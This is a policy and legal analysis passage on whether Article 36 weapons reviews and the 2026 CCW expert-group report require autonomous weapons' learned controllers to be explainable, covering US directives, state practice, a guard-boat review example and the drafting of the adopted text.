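Article 36 does not require a weapon's software to be explainable. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, reports no state that makes explainability a condition of passing legal review. The United States does require explainable technology in autonomous weapons, but in a policy directive separate from its legal review. Legal reviewers need to understand a weapon's effects well enough to judge whether its expected use is lawful. With a learned controller, this may be hard without some account of how the controller works, so an explanation can be valuable evidence even where no rule requires one.

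### Who has to review, and who does

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I binds more than 170 states. Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to conduct legal reviews. The campaign group Article 36 had put the number at fewer than 30 in 2016, so such counts are rough. By either count, at least 140 parties have no publicly known review process.

States that never joined the Protocol have a duty to review weapons only if the duty is also customary law, meaning that states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it. This is hard to show for a widely joined treaty, because its parties may be complying only because they joined it, and few states remain outside it to show what they think the law is. Lawyers call this the Baxter paradox. International courts sometimes overcome this problem by treating very wide membership of a treaty as evidence of custom, especially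 when an earlier treaty contained the same rule. A duty to review weapons appeared as early as the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868.

Buchan sees two obstacles to this argument. Most parties to the Protocol probably do not carry out reviews, and the only two non-parties known to do so, the United States and Israel, do not accept that customary law requires them. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and has declared that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel said in 2016 that legal reviews were the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but it did not call them a customary duty.

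The ICRC derives a duty to review from another source, the obligation in the Geneva Conventions to respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it. Buchan agrees that this obligation requires a review, but only before a state fields a weapon and only for compliance with humanitarian law. Article 36 applies from the moment a state begins to study a weapon and covers all the international law that binds the state. For a learned controller, choosing a decision tree over a neural network costs little at the study stage but may be very expensive once the weapon is finished. A state with only the narrower duty can lawfully wait until then to involve its lawyers.

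China and Russia are both parties to the Protocol, so Article 36 binds them as it binds Britain or Australia. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Russia's V2U drone as fully autonomous and "unburdened by the ethical or regulatory limits the West has". This is an outside judgement about Russian policy and does not establish whether Russian lawyers reviewed the drone.

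### What a reviewer has to know about AI

States may choose their reviewers. Some have standing committees, while others can rely on a single official or even on a commander advised by a military lawyer. Buchan doubts that the last arrangement would work for complex AI, because people on a battlefield cannot easily consult engineers. Reviewers need to know enough about the technology to understand how developers trained a system and what its test results mean, but they do not have to be engineers.

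Buchan describes four difficulties with AI. First, developers cannot always explain why a neural network acts as it does, so even an excellent record of telling combatants from civilians may be "more luck than judgement". Second, a system may act unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings if developers trained it on incomplete or biased data. Third, a system that keeps learning after deployment can develop behaviour that nobody tested. Fourth, an enemy may hack or deceive the system, for example by altering a school bus so that the system misidentifies it as a military transport.

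A readable controller mainly helps with the first of these, and only partly, because the sensing part may remain a neural network. But reviewers could at least check what the controller does with each sensor output, including "unknown".

According to Buchan, technical experts must convince reviewers that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they fail, the reviewers may have to restrict the weapon to defensive purposes, to stable and predictable surroundings, or to use under constant, direct human control. Reviewers would conclude that the state cannot use the weapon lawfully only if such restrictions are unworkable or inadequate. On this reading, a weapon whose makers can explain how it works may simply need fewer restrictions. Buchan offers this as an interpretation of the law and gives no example of a state applying it to a particular weapon.

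Buchan also insists that Article 36 requires only a legal assessment, not a review of a weapon's efficiency, cost or conformity with principles of responsible AI. A government that has promised to use explainable AI may have good reason to reject an opaque weapon, but breaking that promise does not by itself make the weapon unlawful.

Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja set a more demanding standard in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). They think a reviewer needs "a full understanding" of the weapon and must be able to predict what it will do in normal use. They warn that without an explanation of how a system gets from input to output, assessing its reliability may be difficult or even impossible. Few neural networks would pass if a full understanding means being able to follow the software, but the long testing that Wood recommends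 might be enough if reviewers only have to foresee the software's effects.

Goussac and Liivoja base their account partly on consultations with governments and industry, because states publish relatively little about their practice. They found that states which carry out legal reviews consider the result alongside technical, operational and ethical advice. A finding that the weapon's normal use is unlawful should override the other advice, but officials can still reject a weapon found lawful, for example because nobody understands it well enough. The American rules separate legal and policy questions similarly.

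### The American rules

The United States puts an autonomous weapon through up to three processes, which *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes. A law-of-war review, American policy since 1974, assesses whether forces could use the weapon lawfully. Senior officials review whether it meets the Pentagon's policy on autonomy. Test and evaluation establishes what the weapon can and cannot do. All three draw on the same evidence.

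The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, sets out the three questions in a law-of-war review: whether the weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. If the weapon passes, reviewers consider restrictions and the plan for its use, and may recommend training or rules of engagement. None of the three questions is about how the software reaches its decisions, but reviewers may still ask about that, because they would find it hard to rule out that a weapon is indiscriminate if they could not foresee what it will strike.

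Explainability is part of the policy review because Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build weapons with technology and data that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". In an annotated copy published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), Paul Scharre marks the clause as new since the previous version, from 2012.

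The clause covers "technologies and data sources" but does not mention individual decisions. An engineer who can explain how a neural network works, and what data went into it, might satisfy the clause without being able to explain why the weapon made a particular turn. The directive does not define "explainable" or identify the "relevant personnel". It also requires only what is "appropriate", given the possible consequences of an unintended attack or of interference by outsiders. That wording could allow a strict official to demand a readable controller for a dangerous weapon and a lenient one to accept good documentation.

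The senior officials may never consider the clause directly. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research joins them the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second. The Department of Defense directive lists what they have to verify, including that:

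- commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force
- the weapon's design keeps it within the intended time and area, or makes it stop or ask for further instructions
- testing is realistic and allows for possible enemy action
- lawyers have completed a review, which is preliminary at the first stage

The list requires consistency with the department's ethical principles for AI, though it does not repeat the clause on explainability. One of those principles is that relevant personnel should have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology and how it was developed. This again allows for a readable controller but does not require one.

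The directive has clearer rules about what operators see. A weapon's interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by showing which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. It must also give feedback on the system's status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Before fielding, officials verify that both the interface and the "system design" are readily understandable to operators. "System design" probably refers to displays and controls, since the rest of the sentence concerns feedback and on-off procedures, though read literally it could include the controller. A weapon controlled by a neural network can also have understandable displays and controls.

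Many weapons do not need senior approval, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects rather than people. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. All these weapons still need a legal review. An article in War on the Rocks points out that the directive restated an existing requirement.

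The policy may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but does not mention explainability. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Steerability is closer to interpretability because it means shaping a system's "internal behavior" to pursue given objectives, but developers can do that by training a neural network that nobody can interpret.

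The 90 days ended on 3 September. In late July, Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) still described the update as forthcoming. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton described revising the review requirements as one of the fashionable remedies for slow procurement, and used the directive's senior review as their main example. Congress may also intervene, since a Senate committee has approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). A new directive could keep, strengthen or drop the clause on explainability.

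Outsiders can read these rules but cannot see how officials apply them. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Other states also usually classify their reviews or keep them confidential, although France has suggested exchanging information about procedures. Officials could therefore approve or reject a readable learned controller without the public knowing, and researchers could not check whether its readability affected the decision.

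### Scope and timing in other countries

Buchan draws on public documents from several other states. The documents mostly concern what a state reviews and when. Buchan mentions no requirement in them that a controller be explainable.

Britain conducts its own review of equipment that another country's forces already use, even if that country has reviewed it. Buchan thinks the law requires this of every buyer, because sellers' impressive claims about accuracy or legality may prove untrue in practice. A readable controller could be particularly useful to a buyer, who took no part in the training and may not be able to question the developers.

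A weapon's seller may be unwilling to give reviewers the information they need. Goussac and Liivoja note that companies often hold the necessary performance data, and that contracts and proprietary rights can stop them from sharing it. Sellers could be even more reluctant to share a readable controller, because anyone who sees the whole decision tree can copy it, while test results reveal much less.

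Under Australia's 2024 guide, the review of an autonomous weapon continues from inception through acquisition and into service. Lawyers can therefore influence the choice of controller early, and they have a reason to examine it again later. Australian reviewers can also find a weapon's use "generally lawful" subject to listed considerations.

In a joint 2017 paper, the Netherlands and Switzerland concluded that the review of a missile system must consider a targeting sensor acquired as a critical part of it. Denmark's military manual likewise covers weapons, weapon systems and delivery systems. Reviewers who follow this approach cannot approve an autonomous weapon based on its controller alone, no matter how readable that controller is.

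The scope of a review matters even more when several agents work together. Article 36 covers methods of warfare as well as weapons, and Buchan regards attacks by swarms of AI-enabled drones as a method. A party to the Protocol therefore has to review how the swarm operates as well as the individual drone. The American legal review covers only "weapons or weapons systems", so lawyers could in principle clear each drone without considering the swarm. The Department of Defense directive partly fills this gap by requiring tests to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", but it does not make that analysis part of the legal review.

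CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat software that directs many platforms as a weapon system in its own right. It argues that such software increasingly chooses the targets, while officials still think of an autonomous weapon as a drone or a munition. If the Pentagon adopted that definition, a readable controller on each drone would help reviewers less whenever opaque software directing the drones made the main decisions.

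### A review step by step

Suppose a party to the Protocol wants to buy three uncrewed boats to guard an anchorage against uncrewed boats carrying explosives. Each guard boat has its own controller, and engineers have trained the three controllers together by multi-agent reinforcement learning. An operator on shore can call the guard boats off. The controllers are neural networks in one version and decision trees in the other.

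The reviewers first decide what they have to review. The boats are weapons, their sensors are integral to them, and their use as a team is arguably a method of warfare. The review should cover all of this whichever version the state buys. In the United States, the boats would probably be exempt from senior review because an operator supervises them and they defend a site against objects. The clause on explainability would still apply, but the three senior officials would not enforce it.

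#### Describing the system

The review file might describe the training, reward, simulator and results for the neural networks, but for the decision trees it can also include the controllers themselves. If one branch made a boat attack any vessel that approached at more than 20 knots and did not answer the radio, a lawyer with no technical training could see that this included a civilian speedboat with a broken radio. In a neural network, the same flaw might be found only if a tester thought to try that case.

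The lawyer also needs to know what the controller's inputs mean. If another branch depends on the input "no people aboard", the tree shows how the boat responds to that input, but not how often the input is wrong. Somebody must also confirm that the trees in the file are the ones the boats will run. Since each boat reacts to the others, the file must include all three trees and a description of any messages the boats exchange.

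The reviewers next ask whether a specific rule of international law prohibits or restricts the weapon, and then whether a general rule does. A ban on a type of munition applies regardless of the software that controls the weapon, so the part of the file on specific rules is nearly identical in the two versions.

#### Choosing the tests

Readable controllers can make tests much more efficient. Suppose a decision tree has a dangerous branch that is used in only one of every 10,000 runs. If testers run the boat 1,000 times in randomly chosen conditions, they have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing that branch at least once. Someone who has read the tree knows the branch exists and can set up the conditions that trigger it.

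This advantage shrinks as the team grows. A tree six questions deep has up to 64 leaves, so 64 well-chosen tests could exercise every action of one boat. Three such boats have up to 64 × 64 × 64, or 262,144, combinations of leaves. Many of these could never occur, but the rest are too many to test one at a time on the water, and their order may matter too. Testers would have to return to simulation, where they can use the trees to focus on the more worrying combinations.

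#### Setting conditions of use

Buchan gives the example of an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only in suitable conditions. The conditions in this example come from recognition tests, and a readable controller would hardly change them.

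It could, however, lead to other conditions. If the trees have no branch for a lost radio link, the reviewers can see that the boats will carry on as before when the operator can no longer reach them. They might approve the boats only for places where the link is dependable, or ask the engineers to add a branch that stops the boats. They can check the new branch themselves.

People who read the controller may also find that it cannot follow a proposed condition. For example, a boat cannot follow a rule against attacking in thick fog if none of its inputs measures visibility. The commander then has to apply the rule, by not activating the boats in thick fog and by calling them off if it comes down later.

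### Updates and continued learning

The boats' software will not stay the same for long. States and scholars have different rules for when a change requires another review:

| Source of the rule | What calls for another review |
|---|---|
| US senior review | Algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them |
| US Army legal review | Soldiers substantially change a fielded weapon's intended use or anticipated effects |
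| Britain | Any change in a system's use or capability |
| Australia | Review continues through the whole life of an autonomous weapon |
| Buchan | A material change, judged case by case |

Buchan's example of a material change is defensive software that at first works only inside a state's own networks and then gains the ability to pursue an enemy into the enemy's networks. Making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel would not be material. Most updates to learned software are harder to classify. Wood and Hamilton point out that in models with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, a small change to the data or training can alter behaviour significantly, often in ways that are hard to work out. The tests a review requires may take longer than developing the next version.

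With a decision tree, reviewers can compare the old and new versions line by line. If the only difference is that a boat now begins an interception at 150 metres instead of 200, they can focus their questions on that change. Retraining on slightly different data can also produce a completely different tree, and reviewers then know at once that the earlier analysis no longer applies. But even a small change in one boat's tree may have large effects, because the other two boats were trained to work with the old version.

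Comparing controllers can also miss the most important changes. McKee and Colclough describe a scenario from a 2025 symposium in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them as military targets. Engineers respond with a software update that changes the sensing part's output but may leave the controller unchanged. A reviewer who compared only the decision trees would then find no difference, although the weapon would now attack things it used to ignore, perhaps including some civilian vehicles.

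Forces fighting in Ukraine adapt their platforms and software within days, and McKee and Colclough expect that weapons with learned targeting will sometimes need an update within hours. The US Army sends legal reviews to a single office, the National Security Law Division. McKee and Colclough call this office a "single point of failure" that cannot keep pace. They suggest letting lawyers in the field do preliminary reviews, passing some categories of review to theatre commanders and their legal staff, or creating a board that could fast-track urgent cases. In one variant, headquarters would approve a basic system and leave later modifications to the theatre. They also want the Army to decide when retraining a weapon on new enemy tactics requires a new legal review.

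Readable controllers would suit this kind of delegation. Buchan objects to battlefield reviews because the lawyers there lack technical help, but a lawyer needs much less help to compare two short decision trees than two neural networks. The objection still applies to the sensing part, which enemies try to defeat by disguising their tanks.

Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, to advise on request, so that review runs alongside development. If review begins only when a weapon is ready to deploy and reviewers find a defect, engineers have to rework every version built on the faulty one. While engineers are still choosing between a decision tree and a neural network, the advisers could also explain how much a readable controller would help reviewers. The advisers would be less independent than an outside reviewer, since the company could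 ignore them, so the state would still need its formal review.

All these arrangements are designed for changes that someone decides to make. A weapon that learns during operations changes without any such decision, and possibly without anyone noticing. Buchan accepts that such a system may develop unlawful behaviour that even thorough testing missed, but rejects the view that states must review AI weapons continuously. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a rule about material changes works only if somebody detects the change, and with a neural network the first sign might be an attack on the wrong target.

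Australia's lifelong review deals with this problem more directly, although reviewers would still need to know when to check a weapon. The US Department of Defense directive requires monitoring after a weapon enters service and tests to ensure that changes have not degraded critical safety features. It also requires developers to show that they can quickly reprogram the system to correct unintended behaviour. This is a sensible precaution, but each change creates another version to check.

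A readable controller would make limited learning easier to approve. For example, reviewers could allow the boats to adjust the interception distance between 150 and 250 metres but forbid any change to the questions in the tree. They could assess the whole range in advance, and the boats could record every adjustment. If three boats adjusted at once, reviewers would also have to assess combinations of distances, which would soon become difficult with many adjustable numbers in the trees. It would be simpler to freeze the controllers before the review and treat each retrained version as a modification. Reviewers would then know which controllers they had approved, but the boats would be unable to adapt during a mission.

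## What the UN expert talks have agreed

National rules mostly let each state decide how well its reviewers must understand a learned controller. An international agreement could remove that choice, and states have been discussing one in Geneva since 2014. On 4 September 2026, their expert group adopted by consensus a report calling for weapons whose use and anticipated effects people can understand. The July 2026 draft had also required the weapons to be explainable, but the chair dropped that word in the final week. An engineer can therefore still choose an opaque controller, as long as somebody can show by other means what the weapon will do.

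### How the group works

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, booby traps and incendiaries. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the yearly meetings began in 2014 and became a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2017. The convention has 128 parties and the group adopts its reports by consensus, so one state can block wording that the other 127 support.

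In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. From 2024 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of comments. The UN publishes transcripts of the sessions, such as *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026), which covers the opening day of the final week. Speech-recognition software produces the transcripts, so they are a good guide to each state's position but less reliable for its exact words.

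### From the guiding principles to the December 2025 draft

In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, that people remain responsible because responsibility cannot be transferred to a machine, and that states must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. The principles mention control only in the phrase "a responsible chain of human command and control". They contain nothing about predicting, understanding or explaining what a weapon does. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that published Boulanin's study of weapons reviews, recorded continuing disagreement that year over whether any further regulation was needed.

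The group's 2019 report also listed risks that states should consider, as appropriate, including unintended engagements and loss of control of the system. An opaque controller could plausibly increase both risks, but a state can consider them without changing its software.

In den Bosch introduced the rolling text at the group's second session of 2024. The version of November 2024 began with a definition of the weapon, and the version of May 2025 restricted its use to objects that are military by nature, such as warships. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, is a fuller draft (LAWS is the group's abbreviation for lethal autonomous weapons systems). It would forbid the use of a weapon whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and it lists measures for achieving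 this:

- the people responsible for the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting targets, duration, area and the number of engagements
- the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission
- people can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can deactivate or destroy itself

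States should also conduct legal reviews, and repeat them for any modification that significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. They should make sure people understand the weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects by testing it, simulating its use realistically and training its operators. They should also provide "understandable human-machine interfaces".

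These clauses all concern what the weapon does, what it cannot do, or what appears on the operator's screen, and none covers how the controller reaches its decisions. A state could meet every clause with a neural network if it tested the weapon well enough and limited it tightly enough.

### Four words that came in and went out

At the March 2026 session, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, objected to the gap. In *Box IV* (2026), the coalition asked the expert group to restore predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The chair's next rolling text, of 5 June, contained all four, and In den Bosch copied it into the draft final report in July. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the new clause as imposing the four requirements on the "operation and functioning" of the weapon. So for about three months,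 states had a draft that applied to the software as well as its effects.

Several states supported the clause in the debate on the afternoon of 2 September, according to the United Nations transcript. Mexico welcomed predictability, explainability and traceability as a basis for meaningful human control. Spain called them cornerstones of compliance with humanitarian law, and Peru and Panama wanted to keep the clause. Ukraine, which is at war and uses such weapons, defended predictability and reliability as "ordinary common sense", because any responsible user wants a weapon to have them.

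Other states accepted the words but worried about how strict they were. France, Australia, Japan and Singapore wanted "adequately" or "sufficiently" in front of them. Singapore said that several delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, had repeatedly asked what standard of predictability and reliability the clause required. The question is reasonable because no weapon is perfectly predictable, and a clause without a qualifier could be read as requiring perfection.

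Britain thought "traceable" was unclear. Some delegations took it to mean tracing a weapon back to an accountable person, whereas engineers use it for the ability to reconstruct a system's data and decision logic. Britain suggested referring only to explainability. The revised draft that In den Bosch circulated the next morning instead kept "traceable" and dropped "explainable".

In den Bosch told the group that some delegations did not regard the terms in the paragraph as agreed terms of humanitarian law, or think they had a shared meaning. The United Nations transcript of that morning does not name these delegations or give a separate reason for removing explainability. In the afternoon Chile put its concern on record but was ready to accept the text, and Stop Killer Robots said it did not see why the word had been removed.

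The other three words stayed in the text for about another day. On Friday evening, 4 September, the chair stopped the clock so that the group could finish its work before the mandate formally expired. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report leaves out predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The organisation names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text, though it considers the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

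| Word | 2019 principles | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | 3 September draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Understand | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Predictable | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Reliable | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Traceable | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Explainable | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Control | chain of command only | human judgement and control | human judgement and control | control and human judgment | control and human judgment |

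### What the missing words would have required

Dropping the word "predictable" probably matters least. On 2 September, an academic delegate speaking for Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security argued that if a weapon's effects can be anticipated, they are essentially predictable. The rules on proportionality and precautions already require some predictability, though they don't use the word.

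The delegate thought the group could also drop the other labels if it spread their substance through the text. The clauses on testing and biased data already covered reliability, and the clause on understanding the weapon's use and effects covered explainability. Traceability was the least well covered, so the delegate proposed a sentence under which states would keep records, such as operational logs, so they could review what a weapon had done.

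The adopted report covers explainability much less well than predictability. In 2020, UNIDIR distinguished AI that does what people expect from AI that does so for reasons they can grasp. A person who understands a weapon's effects knows what it will hit and how often it will be wrong, but may have no idea why.

Even so, "explainable" might have required less of engineers than it seems to. On 3 September, Nottingham University suggested to the group that explainability be defined as understanding a weapon's inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions. This definition leaves out the steps between input and output, so a neural network could meet it once long testing had given people the kind of understanding that Wood's handler has of a dog. Britain suggested wording under which performance, behaviour and outputs should be explainable to those who decide on the weapon's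 development and use. That is a little more demanding, because explaining an output usually involves giving a reason for it, but the reason could come from a post hoc explanation, which might be wrong.

Britain's understanding of traceability would have given engineers the best reason to build readable controllers. Investigators can easily reconstruct the logic of a decision tree, but they can repeat a neural network's calculation exactly and still not know what it meant. Nottingham's weaker definition required only that people can record and reconstruct inputs, outputs and behaviour, which a good log would make possible for any controller.

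The chair made a smaller change that also affects readable controllers. The December draft called on states to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and effects. On 3 September In den Bosch said that understanding is difficult to ensure, and changed the wording so that states would ensure only that the capabilities and effects "can be understood". In den Bosch used the same phrase to describe the adopted report at the preparatory meeting a week later, which is transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

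The new wording suits readable controllers because a short decision tree is understandable even if nobody has read it. A state could therefore install such a tree, train nobody to read it and still claim to have met part of the clause. The December wording would have required the state to show that its personnel actually understood the weapon.

### Control over effects

In the last week the group also changed the phrase "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, Israel supported the change because it feared that some readers would think the older phrase required continuous human control while the weapon operates. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement earlier, when they design the weapon, set its operational parameters and decide whether to activate it. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where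 a threat may arrive within seconds and a person would have no time to intervene.

The ICRC agreed with part of this. It told the group that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. People must therefore be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. On this view, they don't have to understand how the controller works if they can limit its effects in other ways.

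"Anticipate" is also a fairly modest standard. Singapore pointed out that decisions under humanitarian law are judged by what was foreseeable when they were made, and that perfect prediction is not required. Canada wanted the text to refer to effects that people can reasonably anticipate. A commander who expected a certain result on good evidence has met the standard even if the weapon does something else. For a team of learned controllers, the dispute will be about what counts as good evidence. Test results might be enough in familiar conditions. Where there was little testing, a reviewer who had read the controllers would have better grounds for predicting their behavior than one who had not.

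### Where states and campaigners stood on explanation

The United States told the group on 3 September that its main remaining concern was legal accuracy. It wanted the text to state legal principles correctly and to make clear when it was describing something else. Predictability and explainability are not terms of humanitarian law, so an American lawyer could think them desirable and still object to a sentence that presented them as duties. This would fit American practice, which treats explainability as a matter of policy rather than law. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, the United States also had technical objections to the paragraph forbidding weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate.

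Russia wanted to shorten the clause on testing, which it found heavy and hard to understand. It also proposed adding the 2019 list of risks to the text. At the preparatory meeting a week later, Russia said that human control is important for complying with the law, but that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. If states accept that, each would also decide whether its controllers need to be readable.

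China said less in public about specific wording. On 3 September it told the group that some of its concerns about specific paragraphs had gone unanswered, without saying which. In a 2022 working paper for the group, China had said that one of the characteristics of an unacceptable weapon is that it learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect. This objection concerns one kind of unpredictability, and a controller that does not change after training would satisfy it whether or not anyone could interpret the controller.

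The states that most want a treaty also tended to defend the four words. Mexico, Peru, Panama and Chile all defended them, at least in part. None of these states asked for a particular kind of controller, and Peru spoke of the explainability of the weapon's effects rather than of its software.

The ICRC wanted to keep the July clause because it thought the four requirements and the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects together put the existing rule against indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. In August it asked for two additions, both limits on use: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and the restriction to objects that are military by nature, which the chair had removed.

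Stop Killer Robots argued that explainability had always been one of the measures to ensure that people "sufficiently functionally" understand a system. The word "functionally" suggests that the campaign cares more about knowing what a weapon does than about reading its code. The campaign also wanted the measures of human control to be a minimum, and feared that states would choose among them instead.

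In March, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, that Russia and the United States were among the states opposing a new binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, that had said by August they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. States did not divide in exactly the same way over explainability. Britain, for example, had been one of its clearest supporters at the talks but did not join Austria's call in September for a mandate to negotiate.

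### Legal reviews and the word "must"

The group argued more about whether legal reviews are compulsory than about what reviewers should examine. Under the chair's draft of 3 September, states must conduct legal reviews in accordance with their obligations under international law. The United States wanted to delete "must". Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, objected to wording taken from Article 36 of that treaty. Ukraine replied that a clause on reviews would not impose the Protocol on anyone, since some states outside it have effective review procedures and some parties have none.

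A few hours before the adoption, paragraph 37 on legal reviews still contained "must". Turkey then said for the record that it understood the paragraph to mean that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations and that the text would create no new ones, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. If other states read the paragraph the same way, it adds little to their existing duties.

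Turkey also stated that nothing in the report requires states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. The December draft had encouraged states to exchange their review practices voluntarily, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. A readable controller such as a decision tree is source code, so under Turkey's reading a state could describe how it reviews the controller without showing it to anyone.

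The duty to review modifications met more resistance. The December draft covered any change with a "significant" impact on targeting functions or anticipated effects. Britain preferred "material" because the term is more familiar to weapons reviewers. By 3 September the United States said that it could not accept the sub-paragraph at all. Brazil, which considered the matter absolutely central, recalled an earlier American suggestion to refer instead to substantial changes in the circumstances in which states can lawfully use the weapon. Under that wording, developers who retrained a team of controllers could argue that no new review was due if the permitted circumstances stayed the same, even though the team might now behave quite differently within those circumstances.

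In the same week the chair, In den Bosch, deleted a paragraph under which states would refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully. Some states rejected the treaty-like word "shall", and In den Bosch thought "should" might weaken existing obligations. Germany, Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion.

### Which parts of a network need review

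The report defines the weapon more loosely than earlier drafts did, as the international lawyer Aurel Sari explains in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The November 2024 draft described an "integrated combination" of weapons and technological components, and the June 2026 draft required the components to be "functionally integrated". The adopted paragraph 25 refers to "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and lethally engage a target without intervention by its operator.

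Sari reads the older wording as a test of necessity. A missile battery's launcher is part of the weapon because the battery cannot fire without it. A military weather station is not part of the weapon, even if it sends the battery useful data, because the battery can fire without the station. In den Bosch told the group that the new wording "ultimately conveys the same meaning". Sari doubts this, because components can operate together much more loosely than functional integration suggests.

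The difference is greatest in a network. One sensor may detect a possible target, a second may confirm it, and whichever weapon is nearest may attack it. The next time, other parts of the network may do each job. Sari concludes that the combination that counts as the weapon can change with the circumstances, and that it may not be possible to determine it in advance. The word "capable" widens the definition further, since a component might fall within it just because it could contribute to an attack. Article 36 might then require states to review equipment that is not a weapon, and Sari finds it unclear whether states intended this.

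Suppose three guard boats receive reports of approaching vessels from a harbour radar built to manage shipping. Under the necessity test, the radar is part of the weapon only if the boats cannot work without it, but under the new wording it could become part of the weapon whenever the boats use its data. If a patrol aircraft supplies the reports one night instead, it may replace the radar as part of the weapon, and the combination in use would no longer be the one the reviewers approved.

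Readable controllers would help a little here. Each boat's decision tree shows which inputs affect its choices, so a reviewer can trace those inputs to the equipment that supplies them and see that other components have no influence on the controller. With a neural network, the reviewer also has a list of inputs but does not know which ones matter. However, the trees cannot settle whether the law requires a separate review of a radar that supplies those inputs.

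Just before the adoption, the chair recorded two further points about paragraph 25. First, the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Second, it depends on who chose the target. A system appears to fall outside the definition if the people planning an attack have picked a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation. It remains inside if they have named only a class, such as "uncrewed boats", and the system decides which members to attack. The same system with the same controllers could therefore count as an autonomous weapon on one mission and not on the next.

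### The mandate of November 2026

The adopted report contains non-binding recommendations to the convention's parties. At their Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, the parties agreed on a two-year mandate to develop an instrument, without deciding its legal form. Sessions will take place in March and in August–September 2027.

This goes further than the previous mandate, which covered only the elements of an instrument, but not as far as Austria wanted in September, when it asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol.

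The legal form of any future instrument will determine how much its wording matters to reviewers. If it is a binding protocol and "explainable" is restored to the text, every state that joins it and is also a party to Additional Protocol I will have to consider explainability in its Article 36 reviews. In a political declaration, the same word would have about the same standing as the Pentagon's policy, and a reviewer could clear an opaque weapon without breaking any rule.

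States may well restore the missing words. Chile called the September text a starting point, and Norway said states would have to debug and improve it. The states that objected to the words will also take part in the new talks.

### Which clauses a readable controller would help to meet

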